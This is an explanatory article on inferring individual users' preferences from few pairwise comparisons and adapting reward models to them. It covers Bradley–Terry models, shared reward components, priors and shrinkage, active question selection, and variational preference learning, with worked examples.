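# Inferring a user's preferences from few examples, and adapting language models to new preference profiles

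## What is inferred about a user, and from what data

Personalised preference learning adapts a language model to one person's tastes, such as whether they prefer a two-line answer or a full page, and formal notation or an analogy. Few users write these tastes down, so a system has to estimate them, usually from very little evidence. The estimate is useful only if it holds for requests the user has not made yet.

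*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss". One possible reply mentions the support of the user's faith, while another is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. A devout user may choose the religious reply and a secular user the other, and neither is mistaken. If a developer pools such choices from many people and 60% chose the secular reply, a scoring rule fitted to the pool will rank that reply higher for everybody, because it has only one score for each reply. The other 40% of users then get the reply they would have turned down. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same 60/40 split between direct answers and answers with caveats. Gârbacea points out that the harm accumulates for a person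 who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and style all at once.

### Comparisons, rewards and profiles

A pairwise comparison records a prompt, two responses to it, and which response the user preferred. A reward model scores responses to prompts, and is trained to score preferred responses above rejected ones. Developers use it to pick the best of several drafts or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train the language model itself to produce responses that score well.

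The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B it sets

P(user chooses A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a single reward can't be interpreted by itself.

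In the bereavement case, the Bradley–Terry score difference that best fits the pooled data is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the secular reply. This would be accurate if everyone slightly preferred the secular reply, but the real population may contain nobody with that preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking. More pooled data makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise, but the model still does not represent those differences.

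A personalised reward model takes a description of the user as an extra input, commonly in one of two forms. One is a preference vector, a short list of numbers saying how much the person values each of several response features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a linear form, in which the reward is the sum of the feature scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it. Suppose the features are religious consolation and brevity, and the religious reply scores (1, 0) and the secular one (0, 1). A user with weights (2, 0.5) gives the religious reply a reward of 2 and the secular one 0.5, and so chooses the religious reply 82% of the time. A user with weights (−1, 0.5) for the same features chooses it 18% of the time.

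Features can be reward-model scores instead of named qualities. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of ten existing reward models, and each of its simulated users is a different weighting of the ten. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) adds a temperature, a number that divides the reward difference before it enters the formula. At a low temperature the user almost always picks the higher-scoring response, and as the temperature rises their choices become closer to random. The weights describe what the user likes, and the temperature describes how reliably their choices reflect it.

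A persona instead describes the user in words, such as "a devout retired nurse who dislikes long answers". A person may write it by hand, or a language model may invent it or infer it from the user's history. A persona can include a taste that nobody thought to define as a feature. But another model, generally a language model, has to make predictions from the description, and its own assumptions about retired nurses affect those predictions. A "preference profile" is everything that distinguishes one user's preferences from another's, in either form.

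### The data, and how little of it there is

Pairwise choices are the standard evidence, but a deployed assistant may have other kinds. Gârbacea separates explicit feedback (ratings, corrections, stated preferences) from implicit feedback, such as how a user edits a draft or how a conversation goes. Edits are fairly informative because a rewritten paragraph shows what the user wanted instead. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and the user may have disliked both. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a framework in which a language model observes a person's revisions to summaries and emails and adapts later drafts so that they need less editing. A user's messages and past writing are often the most plentiful source and the least direct, since a person who writes tersely may not want terse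 replies.

Each person contributes few items. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries and produced 821 usable judgments, about nine each. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, the median annotator contributed 26 conversations, against 6 in the earlier PRISM dataset. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how methods adapt to new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per user, which is a lot by these standards.

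The count also overstates what the data can reveal. If neither response in a pair mentions faith, the choice between them doesn't show whether the user likes religious consolation. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models, and found that on average only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. Instructing the models to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%. Without that instruction, a user could make hundreds of choices and reveal nothing about this preference.

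The shortage of data about each user is much older than language models. Decision analysts studied it as preference elicitation, the problem of advising someone whose values can be learned only by asking tiring questions. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a method that starts from a probability distribution learned from similar people, asks whichever question is expected to improve the decision most, and stops once the expected loss from stopping is small. On records from 51 women considering prenatal tests, with 108 possible outcomes to value, the method needed two to four questions on average at the looser of two stopping thresholds. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the same trade-off between the effort of answering and the quality of the decision. In recommender systems the shortage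 is called the "new user problem", because a site that suggests films by comparing people's ratings has no ratings from someone who has just joined. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) tested ways of choosing which films to ask about, first in simulation and then on 351 people signing up to the MovieLens site. One strategy, which looked for films similar to those already rated, collected many more ratings than random selection. Yet in simulation 57 of its ratings gave predictions about as accurate as 8 random ones, probably because it kept asking about the same sort of film. Zollo and colleagues observe that exploration is even harder with language models, because there are far too many possible responses to try out on one user. A system therefore has to use what it has learned about other people.

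### Three meanings of a "new profile"

Borrowed knowledge may fit some users better than others. A user is "seen" if their choices helped to train the shared part of a model, and "unseen" otherwise. *PerSPL* (2026) describes the usual test for unseen users, few-shot adaptation, in which the model adapts to a small "support set" of a new user's comparisons and then has to predict other comparisons by the same user. Unseen users can be new in quite different ways, and success with one kind is weak evidence about the others.

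The mildest case is a new user from the same population as the training users. For example, researchers recruit a thousand people, train on nine hundred and test on the rest. The test users are much like people in the training group, so a method may succeed by matching each new user to similar training users.

A new combination of familiar traits is a harder test. P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset that Dong and colleagues analysed, varies three traits (expertise, informativeness and style) with two opposite settings each, which makes eight possible personas. One could train a method on seven personas and test it on the eighth. The training data would then include every setting of every trait, but not the eighth persona's combination. A method that memorised the seven personas would fail, while one that learned the three traits separately might succeed.

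A new user may also have a trait that no training user had. If nobody in training cared whether a reply was religious, nothing in training led the model to learn a feature for it. When users are represented as vectors, a new person or a new combination of traits needs only different weights on existing features, but no choice of weights can express a preference whose feature is missing. The new user's own examples have to supply both the feature and its weight. A persona can at least name the trait, provided that the language model reading it already knows what the words imply.

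### How to measure success

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons held out when inferring the user's preferences that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure suits reward models because their raw scores have no absolute meaning, but it only tests how well the model ranks existing responses, not whether the assistant writes better ones.

Researchers compare two systems by win rate, the share of direct contests in which a judge prefers one system's response to the other's. The judge may be the user, another person or a language model, and the choice matters a good deal. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately about personalised responses, and concludes that the user concerned should ideally be the judge. The win rate also depends on which verdicts are counted. *The Missing Coefficients*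 leaves out ties and verdicts that change when the judge sees the two responses in the opposite order. A system with 40 wins, 40 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 50% if ties are left out and 40% if they are included in the total.

Neither number is very informative without a non-personalised baseline, which is one reward model or one policy (the language model that writes the responses) fitted to everyone's data and used unchanged for each user. An accuracy of 70% is good if the baseline reaches 55% but poor if it reaches 72%. The baseline should also be trained on the same data as the personalised model, because otherwise a gain may come from the extra training rather than from personalisation.

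### What caps the gain

Dong and colleagues use "room for personalization" to mean the gap between the accuracy of a non-personalised model and the consistency of individual users. Personalisation adds nothing if everybody prefers the same response, because the non-personalised model already predicts it, and it can help little if a person's choices are half random, because no knowledge of that person will predict them well.

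A little arithmetic shows how narrow it can be. Suppose users disagree about which response is better on a share d of comparisons, that a fraction m of them hold the minority view there, and that everyone picks the response they favour with probability p. A perfect personalised model is right with probability p. The best pooled model matches it where users agree, but on contested comparisons it sides with the majority and is right only (1 − m)p + m(1 − p) of the time. The difference, averaged over all comparisons, is

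largest possible gain = d × m × (2p − 1).

| Users | d | m | p | Best pooled accuracy | Best personalised accuracy | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some disagreement, fallible choices | 30% | 40% | 80% | 72.8% | 80% | 7.2 points |
| Same disagreement, perfectly consistent | 30% | 40% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 12 points |
| Evenly split on everything, perfectly consistent | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

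So the same method could look seven times better on the last population than on the first without being any better. The average also doesn't show who benefits. If the same 40% of people are in the minority every time, then in the first row each of them could gain 18 points, and no one else could gain anything.

Real datasets are spread across this range. Dong and colleagues find that in P-SOUPS at least one user dissents on every comparison, and the majority's choice matches individual users only 51% to 59% of the time. In a set of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, at least one annotator dissents on 49% of comparisons, and the majority's choice matches each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If they are right, and the majority vote is about as accurate as the best pooled model, personalization could improve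 accuracy on the Reddit data by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the annotator. The synthetic users, by contrast, are perfectly consistent by construction.

Agreement with a majority label can overstate consensus because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that individuals match the majority label of three annotators about 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, but this rate cannot fall below 67%. These figures imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 39% of the harmlessness items and 30% of the helpfulness items that had a majority label.

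Self-agreement is harder to measure, because it requires asking people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days. They preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The ceiling on prediction accuracy could be higher than 68%, since both answers contain noise and a prediction has to match only one of them. If every choice is equally noisy, a person who picks the favoured response 80% of the time will agree with themselves on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats, and the ceiling is 80%. If some choices are firm and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling is 68%. The true ceiling is presumably between these two values, and with so few people the 68% agreement rate could easily be off by ten points.

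People also contradict themselves for different reasons, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey and decision research. Some respondents have no opinion and answer out of politeness. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, so someone might choose A over B in 75% of contexts, a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. A Bradley–Terry model with a temperature treats both as the same kind of noise, although respondents with no opinion have no preference to personalise to. Even annotators who answer consistently may interpret a question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will pass a repeat test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste when a clearer question might have removed it.

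## Estimating a user's weights on shared reward components

A reward model trained only on one person's answers needs far more answers than most people give. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Factor models need fewer because they learn most of the reward function from other people. They assume that a small number K of scoring functions, the shared reward components, can describe everybody, and that users differ only in the weight they give to each:

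r(x, A) = w₁φ₁(x, A) + w₂φ₂(x, A) + … + w_K φ_K(x, A)

Here φ₁(x, A) is the first component's score for response A to prompt x, and the weights w₁ to w_K form the user's preference vector w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user chooses A over B with probability σ(w · z), where z is A's component scores minus B's and w · z is the weighted sum of those differences. The bereavement example used the same linear reward with features picked by a person, whereas a factor model's components are learned during training.

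The idea of shared reward components is older than language models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to collaborative ranking, which represents rewards as a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The method assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. A film site can store those few rows directly, with one number per film. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so each component has to be a function that can score new text. In LoRe, a pretrained reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text, and each component is a weighted sum of those numbers. With five components, only five weights have to be estimated for each user, instead of the 4,096 that a separate linear model would need.

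### Training components and weights together

The training data record only who compared which responses and what they chose. Both the components and the weights are unknown, and training has to find them at the same time. LoRe does so by minimising

Σ over users (1/n) Σ over that user's n comparisons log(1 + e^(−w · z)),

where z is the preferred response's component scores minus the rejected one's. Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the user actually made. Dividing by n stops people who rated a lot from dominating the result.

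Finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression if the components are fixed, and so is finding linear components if the weights are fixed. Finding both together is harder because predictions depend on their product, and an optimiser can settle on a poor solution depending on where it starts. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, first computes a good starting point. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then uses singular value decomposition to approximate the table with one of low rank. This gives rough estimates of each user's weights and each pair's component differences. PReF then trains a neural network to predict those differences from the text. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld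 and colleagues left out the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs, particularly for new users.

The decomposition only works if several people have judged the same pair. PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so their judgments don't overlap in this way. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate 50 participants' judgments for each pair, which still filled only about 3% of the table. The components they learned from PRISM partly reflect a language model's predictions of what those participants would like.

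Training also can't determine what the components mean. If a user has a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on formality, replacing the two components with their sum and their difference, and changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, leaves every prediction the same. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, conclude that single components of an unrestricted factor model have no meaning, and they interpret only the combined reward function of a user or a population. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main directions in which their component scores varied. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resemble traits that the simulated users had been given, so the components evidently capture real differences in preference, but a different set of components could have represented the same preferences.

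### Fitting a new user

For a new user, the developer freezes the components and estimates only the weights. PReF chooses the w that maximises

Σ log P(the answer the user gave) − (β/2)(w₁² + … + w_K²).

This is regularised logistic regression. It has a single best solution, so the starting point no longer matters. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting β = 1 is equivalent to assuming, before the user answers anything, that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption is called a prior, and the method returns the most probable weights given the prior and the user's answers.

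Suppose there are two components, brevity and formality, and each gives a draft a score of 0 or 1. A brief informal draft scores (1, 0), for instance, and a long formal one (0, 1). A new user makes three comparisons:

| First draft | Second draft | Difference z | Prefers the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, informal | Long, informal | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Brief, formal | Long, informal | (1, 1) | Yes |
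| Brief, formal | Brief, informal | (0, 1) | No |

Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives two equations:

w₁ = σ(−w₁) + σ(−w₁ − w₂)

w₂ = σ(−w₁ − w₂) − σ(w₂)

Each term on the right is the probability that the model gives to the answer the user did not choose, so more surprising choices have a larger effect on the weights. The solution is about (0.69, −0.11). The brevity weight can be checked by adding σ(−0.69) = 0.33 and σ(−0.58) = 0.36, which gives 0.69. The user apparently likes brevity. The formality weight is close to zero because the second choice pushes it up and the third pushes it down.

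These weights also predict the user's choice between two drafts they have not compared, one brief and informal, the other long and formal. The drafts' component scores differ by (1, −1), so their rewards differ by 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80, and the predicted probability that the user prefers the brief informal draft is σ(0.80), or 0.69.

Now suppose the user sees the first pair again and this time prefers the long draft. The weights fall to about (0.29, −0.05) and the prediction to 0.58. This one contradictory answer removes more than half of the estimated preference for brevity. With so few answers, a careless one can change the estimate as much as one that reflects a real preference.

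### Priors, shrinkage and overfitting

Without the prior, no weights fit the first three answers best. The weights (2, −1) agree with all three, but (4, −2) make the same answers more probable, and (8, −4) more probable still. An optimiser would keep scaling up the weights, and the prediction for the brief informal draft would approach certainty from only three answers. This is overfitting, because the weights fit chance features of a small sample as if they were facts about the user. Adding the contradictory answer keeps the weights finite, but they are still (0.84, −0.42), and the prediction is 0.78, compared with 0.58 when the prior is used.

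A prior pulls the estimate towards its own centre, which is called shrinkage, and the pull weakens as the user gives more answers. Zero is a slightly odd centre, because a person with zero weights is indifferent to everything and the average user presumably isn't. Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, and penalise the deviation, so that a user who has answered nothing gets the population's reward model. Suppose the average user has weights (0, 1), meaning they like formality and don't care about length. Using the population term alone, the predicted probability that the user prefers the brief informal draft to the long formal one is 0.27. With the prior centred on (0, 1), the same three answers produce weights of about (0.59, 0.59) and a prediction of exactly 0.50. Whether this is better than 0.69 depends on whether this user resembles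 the population, and three answers are too few to tell.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the components. If training made the brevity scores ten times larger, a user would need only a tenth of the weight to express the same taste, and a penalty on weights would have little effect on that weight. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalising the size of the reward function that the weights produce. Even so, their model was slightly less accurate after adapting to a new user's first five real choices than when it used the population term alone.

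A single best estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) criticizes LoRe and PReF for this. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the brevity weight falls only from 1 to about 0.84 after three answers, by the usual normal approximation, so the true weight could quite possibly be below zero. Averaging over the plausible weights, instead of using only the best estimates, would lower the prediction from 0.69 to about 0.65.

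They also object that these methods share components between users but estimate each person's weights in isolation, without using information about which combinations of weights are common. In their own method, a trained network maps the user's comparisons to a probability distribution in one pass, with no optimisation for the new user. This distribution is compared with K distributions learned from the population, each matched to a component, and the closer it is to one of them, the more weight that component gets. The objection applies less to methods that shrink towards the population, but those usually shrink towards a single centre, which fits neither group if half the users want short casual replies and the other half want long formal ones.

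### How the main methods differ

LoRe requires every user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, it minimises the same logistic loss as in training, with the components frozen and no penalty. Like a penalty, the constraint stops the weights from growing without limit, but it also stops them from all shrinking together. Given the two components of the worked example, LoRe would put all the weight on brevity after three answers and keep it there after the contradiction, so the prediction would be 0.73 both times. LoRe can give an erratic user a more even mixture of components than a steady user, but not a weaker version of the same mixture.

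LoRe's published accuracies are weak evidence on whether the constraint helps. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code added stray brackets and quotation marks to rejected responses, so the model could identify those responses without learning any preferences. The components all learned to detect this punctuation.

PReF relies on the penalty and does not otherwise restrict the weights, so a weight can be negative. If a user's answers conflict, the weights end up small and the predictions close to 0.5.

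*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of K prototype users. In PAL-B, each prototype has a function that maps a prompt to a point in an abstract space, another function maps a response to the same space, and the prototype's reward is the dot product of the two points. A user who is 70% the first prototype and 30% the second has a reward of 0.7 times the first prototype's reward plus 0.3 times the second's. As Bose and colleagues point out, this is a factor model in which each component is the complete reward function of one prototype.

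PAL-A instead gives each user an ideal point, a weighted average of K prototype points, and a response scores better the nearer it lies to that point. This suits people who want something in the middle. A user who likes replies of about 150 words prefers them to both 50 and 400 words, and no single weight on brevity can express that. PAL-A is nevertheless closer to the other methods than it looks. If f is the shared mapping, y a response in its context and a the user's ideal point, then

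−|f(y) − f(a)|² = −|f(y)|² + 2 f(y) · f(a) − |f(a)|².

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of functions of the response, where only the weights f(a) depend on the user. A preference for intermediate length therefore needs an extra component for squared length, but the reward can keep its linear form.

PAL starts training with random values for the shared functions and mixture weights. For each batch of comparisons, it computes the users' mixtures, scores both responses, and adjusts the functions and weights to reduce the loss. For a new user, it needs to estimate only K mixture weights. Chen and colleagues suggest using the training users' average weights until the new user has answered at least one comparison.

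Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose, practises few-shot adaptation during training. One round goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training users and split each one's comparisons, with 10% for adapting to the user and 90% for testing the result.
2. Give each user a copy of the shared starting weights and move it one gradient step in the direction that best fits the 10%.
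3. Measure how well the adapted weights predict the other 90%.
4. Adjust the starting weights and the components so that one step from the start would have led to better predictions.

A new user's weights then come from taking one or a few steps from the learned start. The start acts like the centre of a prior, and stopping after one step keeps the weights close to it, as a strong penalty would. In the worked example, one step of size 0.5 from (0, 0) gives weights (0.5, 0). Including the contradictory answer halves the length of the step and gives (0.25, 0).

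Cai and colleagues used a step size of only 0.001 on PRISM. Such a small step barely changes the predictions for a user unless the component scores differ greatly between responses. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from the starting weights and components that all users share. In their ablation, removing the learned starting weights lowered accuracy on PRISM by 1.7 percentage points.

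Step 4 also gives extra influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly. It multiplies each user's test loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ separates the harder half of the batch from the easier half and γ controls how sharp the division is. Suppose two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the value Cai and colleagues chose. The easier user's loss is multiplied by 0.40 and the harder user's by 0.60. A high loss can come from unusual tastes or from careless answers, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Cai and colleagues found that focusing on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half reduced overall accuracy and did not help the hardest users. The reweighting added 0.3 points on PRISM.

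The rules for a new user give quite different results on the same answers. Each prediction in this table is the probability that the user prefers the brief informal draft to the long formal one.

| Rule for the new user | Weights after three answers | Prediction | Weights after the contradiction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Grow without limit | Approaches 1 | (0.84, −0.42) | 0.78 |
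| PReF, standard normal prior | (0.69, −0.11) | 0.69 | (0.29, −0.05) | 0.58 |
| Same prior, centred on a population at (0, 1) | (0.59, 0.59) | 0.50 | (0.20, 0.64) | 0.39 |
| LoRe, or PAL-B with the same components | (1, 0) | 0.73 | (1, 0) | 0.73 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, one step of 0.5 from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | (0.25, 0) | 0.56 |

The table puts LoRe and PAL at a slight disadvantage, because each would learn components suited to its own constraint. Still, it shows that with three or four answers, the rule the developer chooses before the user answers anything can matter as much as the answers.

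Choosing the number of components involves a similar compromise. More components can describe more kinds of user, but each adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers. Shenfeld and colleagues, using 40 answers from each simulated user, saw little improvement beyond six components. Cai and colleagues, using the recorded choices of real people, saw little improvement beyond two.

### Why opposite tastes need negative weights

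Suppose a reward model has a single component, and two responses differ on it by z. If user 1 has weight a and user 2 has weight b, their reward differences are az and bz. The users prefer different responses only if az and bz have opposite signs, which is impossible when a and b are both non-negative. In LoRe, the weights must sum to one, so a single weight always equals one and every user has the same reward model. If weights are unrestricted, the users can disagree, for example with a = 1 and b = −1.

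Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with their own method, which allows negative weights, on 60 synthetic users who held opposite preferences on 37% of the response pairs. With one component, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, no better than guessing, while their method predicted 89%.

LoRe also reached 89% once it had two components. If the components are φ and −φ, weights a and b produce a reward of (a − b)φ, which can have either sign. In general, K components with unrestricted weights can be replaced by K + 1 components under LoRe's constraint. With brevity and formality, for example, each user is a point on a plane whose axes are the two weights, and a large enough triangle contains all the users in the training data. Any point in the triangle is a weighted average of its corners, so three components, one for each corner, can represent all of these users. But a new user who dislikes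 formality more than any of them may fall outside the triangle, and LoRe can then only approximate their preferences with the nearest mixture it has.

### Choosing the next question

All of these estimates depend on which comparisons the user happened to make. A system that can choose the comparisons should be able to learn more from each answer.

PReF chooses the pair of responses whose outcome it can predict least precisely. It keeps a running matrix of what the answers have revealed so far,

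H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and p is the predicted probability for each comparison already made. The prior supplies the first term, and every answer adds information about the combination of components on which its two responses differed. For a candidate comparison with difference z, the uncertainty of the predicted reward difference is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z). After the three answers in the worked example, with β = 1, this comes to 0.83 for (0, 1), 0.84 for (1, 0), 1.09 for (1, 1) and 1.27 for (1, −1). PReF would therefore show the user the brief informal draft and the long formal one. This makes sense, because the user has compared drafts that differ in length, in formality, and in both together, but has never had to trade one against the other.

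PReF can compute the most uncertain combination of components and steer a language model to write two responses at opposite ends of it, so it doesn't need a suitable existing pair. The user's answer reduces the uncertainty about that combination, and the next question concerns something else. This avoids the repetitive questioning seen on MovieLens. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

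PReF's rule aims for accurate weights whether or not they affect what the user will receive. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, aim only to find the best response in a fixed pool, usually 20 drafts for a single prompt. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Their method, UserAlign, doesn't learn components from other users. It puts weights on a general-purpose text embedding of 64 numbers, and repeats four steps:

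1. Fit weights to the answers so far, and take the draft with the highest score as the favourite.
2. Among all the weights that are still plausible, look for the ones under which some other draft beats the favourite by the largest margin. That draft is the challenger.
3. If the margin is below a set threshold, stop and return the favourite.
4. Otherwise ask the user to choose between the favourite and the challenger, and remove the weights that the answer makes implausible.

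The decision-analysis method of Chajewska and colleagues had the same aim, but it averaged over a probability distribution for the user's values, while UserAlign considers the worst case.

The difficult part is deciding which weights are still plausible. One version of UserAlign accounts for the noise in the Bradley–Terry model by keeping all weights whose log-likelihood is within a certain allowance of the best fit's. With 64 dimensions and the paper's settings, this allowance is more than 640, and each answer can widen the gap in log-likelihood by at most 3. Since the allowance also grows, this version can't rule out any weights until the user has answered more than 400 questions.

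UserAlign, the method from Pădurean and colleagues, therefore treats answers as free of error. If the user says yes to a comparison with difference z, it immediately discards all weights w for which w · z is negative, which cuts the space in half. The formal guarantee covers only the slow version. In the worked example, the three answers leave only weights where formality is at or below zero and brevity is at least as large as the dislike of formality. The brief informal draft scores highest or ties for highest under all of them. Given a pool of the four drafts, UserAlign would return that draft immediately, while PReF would still collect a fourth answer.

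If the user contradicts the first answer, only the weights (0, 0) are consistent with all the answers. All drafts then tie, and UserAlign stops because no challenger has an advantage. An inconsistent answer can therefore end the questioning when another question would be most useful. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption that answers are consistent by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences within one short task. That is plausible over a few minutes, but the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that it would not hold for long.

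UserAlign also starts over with each prompt, so what it learns from ten comparisons of dinner suggestions doesn't help it recommend a holiday the next day. PReF's weights carry over from one prompt to another, but only to the extent that the same components describe what the user wants in both.

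## Inferring a user with a trained network or a written description

Weight fitting solves a small optimisation problem for each new user. A developer can instead train a network on many users to make predictions directly from a handful of choices. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and a new user requires only a pass through the network. The network learns from the training users how far a few answers should move the estimate, rather than following a set formula, and what it learns may not suit people who differ from those users.

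*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyses a very small network, a transformer with one simplified attention layer. Let z again be the difference between two responses' component scores, and let c be +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. The layer averages c·z over the user's comparisons and multiplies the average by a learned matrix. The result serves as the user's weights. In the worked example of brief and formal drafts, the average over the three answers is (0.67, 0). If the matrix leaves this unchanged, the predicted probability that the user prefers the brief informal draft to the long formal one is σ(0.67), or 0.66. Adding the contradictory answer lowers the average to (0.25, 0) and the predicted probability to 0.56.

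Training can put knowledge about the population into the matrix. If most training users who liked short drafts also disliked formality, the matrix would give a negative formality weight to anyone who chose short drafts. But thirty answers in the same proportions as these three would have the same average, so the prediction would stay at 0.66 despite much stronger evidence. Larger networks can avoid this, though some also start by taking an average.

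### Variational preference learning

In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, the network has two parts. An encoder turns a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden variable u, which is a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language experiments. A decoder then computes the reward of a response from its text and u. The steps are:

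1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. For every comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses.
3. An attention layer merges the comparisons and gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in u.
4. The system draws u = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and joins u to the embedding of a new response. A final network computes the reward.

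*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) calls the fourth step the reparameterisation trick, which is its usual name. All the randomness is in ε, so gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ.

Training adjusts both parts to maximise the average, over users and their choices, of

log P(choice | u) − β KL( q(u | examples) ‖ p(u) ).

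The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of a choice the user made, given a u drawn from the encoder's distribution q. It is high when u helps the decoder predict that choice. In the second term, p(u) is a prior, usually a standard normal distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from it. For one number in u, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. This term therefore penalizes confident estimates of u, and β sets the size of the penalty. PReF also uses a normal prior but applies it when fitting each new user. VPL applies it only in training, after which the encoder just computes μ and σ.

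Pairwise choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied a lot with u. This makes it hard to train one policy for all values of u, because some users' rewards outweigh others'. They therefore replace the reward of a response with the response's average probability of beating a sample of other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1.

VPL can also use the encoder's distribution to choose which questions to ask. For each candidate set, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers, from 4 for two questions to 256 for eight. It then picks the set whose answers would give the most information about u. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed. VPL does the search once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions, whereas PReF chooses each question based on the user's previous answers.

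### How the decoder comes to ignore the hidden variable

The decoder receives the text of the response as well as u, and it can often predict a choice from the text alone. For example, nearly everybody prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. If the decoder learns to use only the text, u has no effect on the reward, and VPL rewards a response the same way for every user. Statisticians call this failure posterior collapse, and it also occurs in other hidden-variable models. Kim and Kim (2026) report it in VPL in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

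The objective itself can lead the encoder to convey no information about the user. Suppose two equally large groups disagree on 30% of comparisons, and every user is perfectly consistent. Where the groups disagree, a decoder that ignores u does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, which has a log-probability of −0.69. Knowing the user's group would raise this to 0, for an average gain of 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.21, over all comparisons. But to separate two equal groups reliably, the encoder needs an average KL divergence of at least 0.69. With β = 1, the objective is therefore higher if u contains no information about the user. Using u can improve the objective only if β is below 0.3, the share of comparisons on which the groups disagree.

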